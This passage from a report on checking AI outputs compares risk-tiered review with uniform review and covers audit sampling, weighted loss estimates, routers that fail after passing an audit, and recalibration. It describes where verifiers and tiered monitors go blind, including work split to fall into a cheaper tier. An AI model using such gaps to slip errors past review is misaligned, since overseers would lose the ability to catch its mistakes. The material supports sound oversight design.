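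The system reviews every change but is selective about which comments it asks engineers to read. A comment is worth posting if the expected benefit of catching a real bug outweighs the time spent checking the comment plus the expected harm of a false alarm. Trębacz and colleagues accept that the system will miss some bugs, because engineers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. The system comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. Authors change their code in response to 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people.

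In a test on known bugs, the reviewer found a large share of the severe ones using a small fraction of the tokens needed to write the code. A larger budget mainly reduced false alarms. The test included only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it can't measure how many others the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

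Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system with three tiers of review. A change that touches security-sensitive files or more than 50 files always gets a full review. Otherwise, the tier depends on how many lines and files changed.

| Tier | Typical change | Review agents | Reviews in 30 days | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 lines | 2 | 24,529 | $0.20 |
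| Lite | Up to 100 lines | 4 | 27,558 | $0.67 |
| Full | Larger or security-sensitive | 7 or more | 78,611 | $1.68 |

These reviews took place between 10 March and 9 April 2026 and cost about $155,000. If each had cost $1.68, the total would have been about $220,000, so the tiers saved at most 29%. The true saving is probably smaller, because a full review of a ten-line change would cost less than a full review of a thousand-line change.

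Cloudflare reports that engineers overrode the system on only 0.6% of changes. This suggests they rarely found it intolerable, but the override rate doesn't measure missed bugs. The number of lines is a rough guide to harm, since a one-line change to a payment limit can do more damage than a long change to a help page. The rule for security-sensitive files addresses part of this problem, but it identifies those files by their path. Cloudflare could test the tiers by giving 500 randomly chosen trivial changes a full review in addition to their usual one and counting the serious bugs that only the full review finds. At the average prices, this would cost at most $840.

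Neither account compares its system with the alternative, so they show that both policies are practical at scale but not which one is better. Even the full review costs less than five minutes of a customer service representative's time at the wage given earlier, and programmers earn more, so reviewing everything is a reasonable choice.

### When each policy does better

Risk-based checking helps most when harm varies widely between outputs. Suppose each of the 1,000 outputs in the earlier example carried the same $5.54 of expected loss, instead of a few carrying most of the total. The best way to spend $150 would then be to run the 15-cent check on every output. This would leave $1,108 of expected loss, the same as before, and sorting the outputs into tiers would not reduce it further.

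The price of the check matters too. A single verdict from Haiku 5.5 costs 0.04 cents, so a router that leaves 700 of 1,000 outputs unchecked saves 28 cents. If one of those outputs contains a $2 error that the check would have caught, the router loses about seven times what it saved. With human reviews at $10 each, the same router would save $7,000. That would cover many missed errors in meeting notes, but just two missed disclosures at $5,000 each would cost more than the router saved.

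The signal also has to work on the given task. In Yang and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-120b's confidence in its own answers had an AUROC of 0.88 on mathematics but 0.58 on one set of biology questions, where routing by confidence would have been close to random. A larger budget can also remove the advantage of a good signal, as it did for the sampling method UAB at sixteen samples per question.

Uniform checking has an advantage when a model makes confident errors, provided that the check uses evidence from outside the model. In the contract test described earlier, a router that skipped Claude Sonnet 5's unanimous answers would have missed about two-fifths of the model's errors.

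Sometimes people are also entitled to equal treatment. Someone who applies for a benefit may reasonably object if a person read their neighbour's application but only a program read theirs, even if dividing the applications this way reduced total errors. An organisation can meet part of this objection by giving everyone the same minimum check and using risk only to decide who gets more, as in the Swedish screening trial.

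### Difficulty is not harm

All the benchmark comparisons in this section count every error equally, as do the earlier tests that divided samples between questions, set separate thresholds for cost groups or pooled a budget across tasks. They test whether a system can find the outputs where extra compute will help. Risk-based checking also has to account for how serious an error in each output would be, which these tests don't measure.

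There are exceptions. *Measure Then Revise* (2026) mentions existing methods that allocate compute by the consequences of errors. The review-value test described earlier gave different impact scores to different kinds of error, although the researchers invented the scores. Cloudflare's rule for security-sensitive files is closer to a real harm tier, but no one has published a comparison of it with uniform review.

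The modest gains on benchmarks may therefore understate what an organisation with very unequal harms can achieve. The large gain in the $150 example is only a calculation, though, and it depends on knowing which ten outputs are severe. If the tier rule misclassified half of them as routine, those five would get at most the 5-cent check. The expected loss from them would be at least $1,000, and the risk-based plan would do no better than the uniform one.

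An organisation can test this on its own work by adding a harm estimate to each output in its labelled sample. An ordinary random sample would contain too few severe errors to compare the two methods. On the example day, one output in 1,000 is both severe and wrong, so a sample of 500 would probably contain none. The organisation should include extra severe outputs and weight the results by each class's actual frequency. It should also look for severe outputs among those the rule classifies as routine, because the comparison otherwise depends on the tiers being right.

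## Auditing the policy while it runs

A labelled sample shows how a policy would have handled past outputs. Once the policy is running, most new labels come from the outputs it sends for review, and these labels don't show how many errors it releases. Suppose a verifier escalates 100 of 1,000 outputs and reviewers find 40 errors. The other 900 could contain no errors or 90, and the reviewers' results would be the same. If the verifier gets worse and escalates only 25 of the errors, reviewers will find fewer errors and the generator will appear to have improved.

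The National Basketball Association has this problem with its reports on refereeing at the end of close games. According to *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (2026), the league reviews every foul the referees call within the reports' scope, but only some of the potential fouls they don't call. Estimating how many fouls they missed therefore requires an assumption about the non-calls the league didn't review.

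Misses can far outnumber false alarms. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes an audit of AI labels on LinkedIn records, including records the AI had not flagged. A pilot of 350 records implied about 22 misses for every false alarm. The organisation should therefore check a random share of released outputs in every tier. Self-adjusting thresholds need random checks for the same reason.

### How many outputs to check

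Checking 5% of 900 routine outputs a day gives 45 a day, or about 300 a week. If 15 of 300 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a margin of

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 300) = 0.025

The true rate is therefore probably between 2.5% and 7.5%. Two weekly estimates near 5% have to differ by about 3.5 points before chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many checks. Even if a week's check of 300 outputs found no errors, the true rate could plausibly be near 1%.

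At $1.08 for a three-minute review, 45 checks a day cost about $49, which is a lot for a tier whose expected loss without checks is only $90 a day. The organisation could check 5% for the first few weeks and after every major change, then drop to 1%. At 1%, collecting 300 results would take almost five weeks.

A lower rate also slows down thresholds that adjust to the results. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, study a simpler version of Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm. They prove that the expected share of errors that escape review differs from its target by at most

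(1/*η* + 1/*γ*)/*n*

where *η* is the step size, *γ* the share of confident outputs that the system checks at random, and *n* the expected number of errors so far. With a step size of 0.05, guaranteeing a difference of at most 2 points takes 1,500 errors if the system checks one confident output in ten, and 6,000 if it checks one in a hundred. The proof assumes that reviewers never make mistakes.

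Having a model do the random checks saves money but can badly distort estimates of low error rates. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that false alarms dominate the estimate when violations are rare. If 1% of outputs are wrong, and the model catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the correct outputs, the estimated error rate will be 2.9%. A person should recheck everything the model flags and a sample of what it passes.

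### Estimating the total loss

When tiers have different audit rates, each error found has to be weighted to account for the outputs nobody checked. If reviewers check one output in 20, each error they find represents about 20 errors in that tier. The table shows invented data for one week, using the tiers from the earlier example.

| Tier | Released | Checked | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors | Harm per error | Estimated loss |
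|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 6,300 | 315 | 6 | 20 | 120 | $2 | $240 |
| Moderate | 630 | 126 | 5 | 5 | 25 | $50 | $1,250 |
| Severe | 70 | 70 | 0 | 1 | 0 | $5,000 | $0 |

The estimated loss is $1,490. Without the weights it would be $262. The moderate tier contributes most of the uncertainty, because five errors in 126 checks are compatible with a loss from about $400 to $2,800. Extra checks there would therefore improve the estimate most.

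Sampling would not work for the severe tier. If severe outputs got only the model check, 4% of them would still be wrong, which means about three errors and $14,000 of loss a week. A 5% sample would contain one of those errors in about one week in eight, so the estimated loss would be $100,000 that week and zero in most others. Nearly all the errors would also reach users. A person should therefore review every severe output before release.

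Even then, the zero in the table covers only errors that the reviewers recognised. To estimate what they miss, the organisation can have a second person read some of the same outputs without seeing the first verdict. It can also add outputs with known errors to the queue and remove them before release.

### What sparse checking gives up

*Conformal Selective Acting* tested how much a system loses by checking fewer outputs. The method considers 15 confidence thresholds and collects evidence on whether each would keep the selective error rate below a limit, here 40%. The evidence works like a bet. Each threshold starts with a stake of 1. With a bet size of 0.5, a right answer multiplies the stake by 1.2 and a wrong one by 0.7. If 40% of answers are wrong, the stake gains nothing on average:

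0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 1

Such a stake has at most a 1 in 150 chance of ever reaching 150. When a stake reaches 150, the system certifies the threshold tied to that stake. The system releases nothing until it has certified a threshold, and then releases outputs using the loosest one certified so far.

The checks must include withheld outputs, because otherwise the system would have no evidence about whether a looser threshold is safe. In the sparse version, the system checks a random share of all outputs and gives each result more weight. The table shows averages from 20 runs of 2,000 mathematics answers each.

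| Outputs checked | Verifier calls | First certification | Outputs released | Selective error rate | Runs that crossed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,000 | Round 70 | 92.8% | 30.7% | 1 of 20 |
| 50% | 1,000 | Round 138 | 86.1% | 29.1% | 3 of 20 |
| 20% | 405 | Round 312 | 70.6% | 24.7% | 6 of 20 |
| 10% | 199 | Round 705 | 46.7% | 17.8% | 6 of 20 |

Checking a tenth of the outputs saved about 1,800 verifier calls (90%), but it delayed the first certification about tenfold and roughly halved the share of outputs released, withholding about 920 more answers. It was a net gain only if avoiding one call was worth more than about half as much as releasing one answer. The tradeoff would improve in a longer run, because much of the loss came from waiting for the first certification. The average error rate stayed well below 40%, but more runs crossed the limit at some point.

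### Policies that pass the audit and then fail

A policy can miss its limits in use even if nothing has changed since the audit. *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* (Hu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with recorded answers and costs from RouterBench, a 2024 benchmark. Each router assigned requests to models or declined to answer them. The researchers built the routers on 20% of the data, audited them on another 20% and used the remaining 60% as later requests. A router had to keep its selective error rate below a maximum (30%, 50% or 70%) and its coverage above a minimum (40% or 60%).

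| Rule for choosing a router | Cases in which it deployed one | Deployed routers that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest that passed the audit | 91.8% | 32.2% |
| Chosen on separate data, then audited | 63.0% | 21.1% |
| Passed with 5 points to spare | 87.7% | 7.3% |
| Passed with 10 points to spare | 86.3% | 1.8% |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 85.8% | 0.7% |

Much of the problem is luck. A router whose true error rate is exactly at the limit passes the test about half the time, so if five such routers are tested independently, at least one passes 97% of the time. Choosing the cheapest router also favours those close to the limits, since weaker models and more refusals both save money. The routers that failed missed by 3.2 points on average, more often because of too little coverage than too many errors.

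Hu and colleagues' method calculates a pessimistic estimate of each router's error rate and coverage, and requires both to meet their limits with a margin of 5 points. Among the qualifying routers that cost at most 25% more than the cheapest, it picks the one with the largest margin. If none qualifies, it deploys nothing. The routers it deployed cost on average about 2.4 times as much to run as the cheapest ones that passed, although the two averages cover slightly different cases.

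The simple 10-point margin did almost as well, with no clear difference in cost. But neither rule can work with a 5% error limit, which leaves no room for such margins. A strict limit needs a larger audit and a statistical test like the one described earlier.

The later requests came from the same benchmark as the audit, so these failures happened without any change in models or users. In real use, such changes would cause more failures.

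### When to recalibrate

Four events should prompt the organisation to test its thresholds again.

| Event | How it shows in the figures |
|---|---|
| New generator | Average confidence no longer matches the share of right answers in random checks |
| New verifier | Scores and the escalated share jump on one day, although the generator's error rate is unchanged |
| Changed mix of requests | Tier sizes and the overall error rate change, but error rates within task types change little |
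| Full review queue | Waits get longer, reviews get shorter and reviewers catch fewer planted errors |

A **new generator** can replace the old one without notice, because companies that host models rarely disclose detailed version information, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026). *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of labelled items whenever the provider, model version or settings change. An old threshold can fail badly after an update. In *Continual Calibration* (2026), the share of Llama-3 8B's answers for which a guarantee held fell by 25 percentage points after further training. Resetting the threshold with 200 examples reduced the drop to 2 points. The threshold needs retesting even if the new generator makes fewer errors overall, because verifiers may accept a larger share of a stronger generator's errors.

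A better generator can also make a sound verifier look broken. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, trained a model on school mathematics problems that required the right answer in the right format. They then tested how well a format verifier separated successful answers from failures. Its AUROC fell from 0.92 before training to 0.51 after it. The trained model almost always got the format right, so nearly all the remaining failures were ones that a format verifier could not detect. Even a perfect one has an AUROC of only

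1 − *q*/2

where *q* is the share of failures with the right format. That share rose from 16% to 96%, so a perfect verifier's score would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.52.

In another of their tests, retraining the verifier on the improved generator's outputs made it worse at catching failures that had become rare. Keeping known failures of each kind in the test and training sets prevents this.

A **new verifier** can be much stricter than the old one. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered essay scores by 133 points, or two-thirds of a grade step on each of five criteria. Before switching, the organisation should run both versions on the same labelled outputs and set a new threshold. The labels must come from outside the verifier. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) found that retraining a verifier on its own labels restored its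 agreement with outside judges only briefly, and by less each time.

When the mix of requests changes, a simple correction to each output's error probability may be enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes one for cases where errors have become more common but still get the same range of scores. If a tier's error rate rises from 5% to 10%, the odds of an error rise from 1:19 to 1:9, a factor of 2.1. Multiplying each output's odds by 2.1 raises a 2% error probability to about 4%. If wrong outputs now get different scores, the organisation needs new labels.

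The share of outputs escalated to reviewers can be misleading when the review queue is full. If the policy releases more outputs without review when the queue is long, that share falls while more errors get through. The organisation should then add reviewers or withhold more outputs, and measure the reviewers' catch rate again.

### Work that moves to a lower tier

Tiers give people a reason to keep their work below the boundary for stricter review. At Cloudflare, a 150-line change gets a full review, but a developer who splits it into fifteen ten-line changes gets fifteen trivial reviews instead. At average prices, those fifteen reviews cost more than the full one ($3.00 against $1.68), and none of them covers the whole change. Developers also split changes for good reasons, so small size alone isn't suspicious.

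A cluster just below a boundary is better evidence. If employees issue 40 refunds of $90 to $100 in a month and only three of $100 to $110, someone should review the 40. The system should also add up related code changes before assigning a tier, just as it should limit the running total of refunds.

Random checks can reveal mislabelled work if reviewers assign a tier without seeing the original label. If 3 of the 315 routine outputs in the weekly sample are actually severe, and each has a weight of 20, then an estimated 60 severe outputs a week are labelled routine, almost as many as the 70 labelled severe. But even if the sample contained none, the true number could plausibly be near 60. The organisation should therefore also take the complete list of payments and account changes from its own systems and confirm that each one went through the severe tier.

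### What to report

Every week, the organisation should report:

- the error rate of released outputs in each tier, with the number checked and the margin of error
- the share of outputs escalated in each tier
- the total cost of checking, including random checks
- the typical and longest delays caused by checks
- the errors that only random checks found, with the estimated loss from similar errors that nobody found
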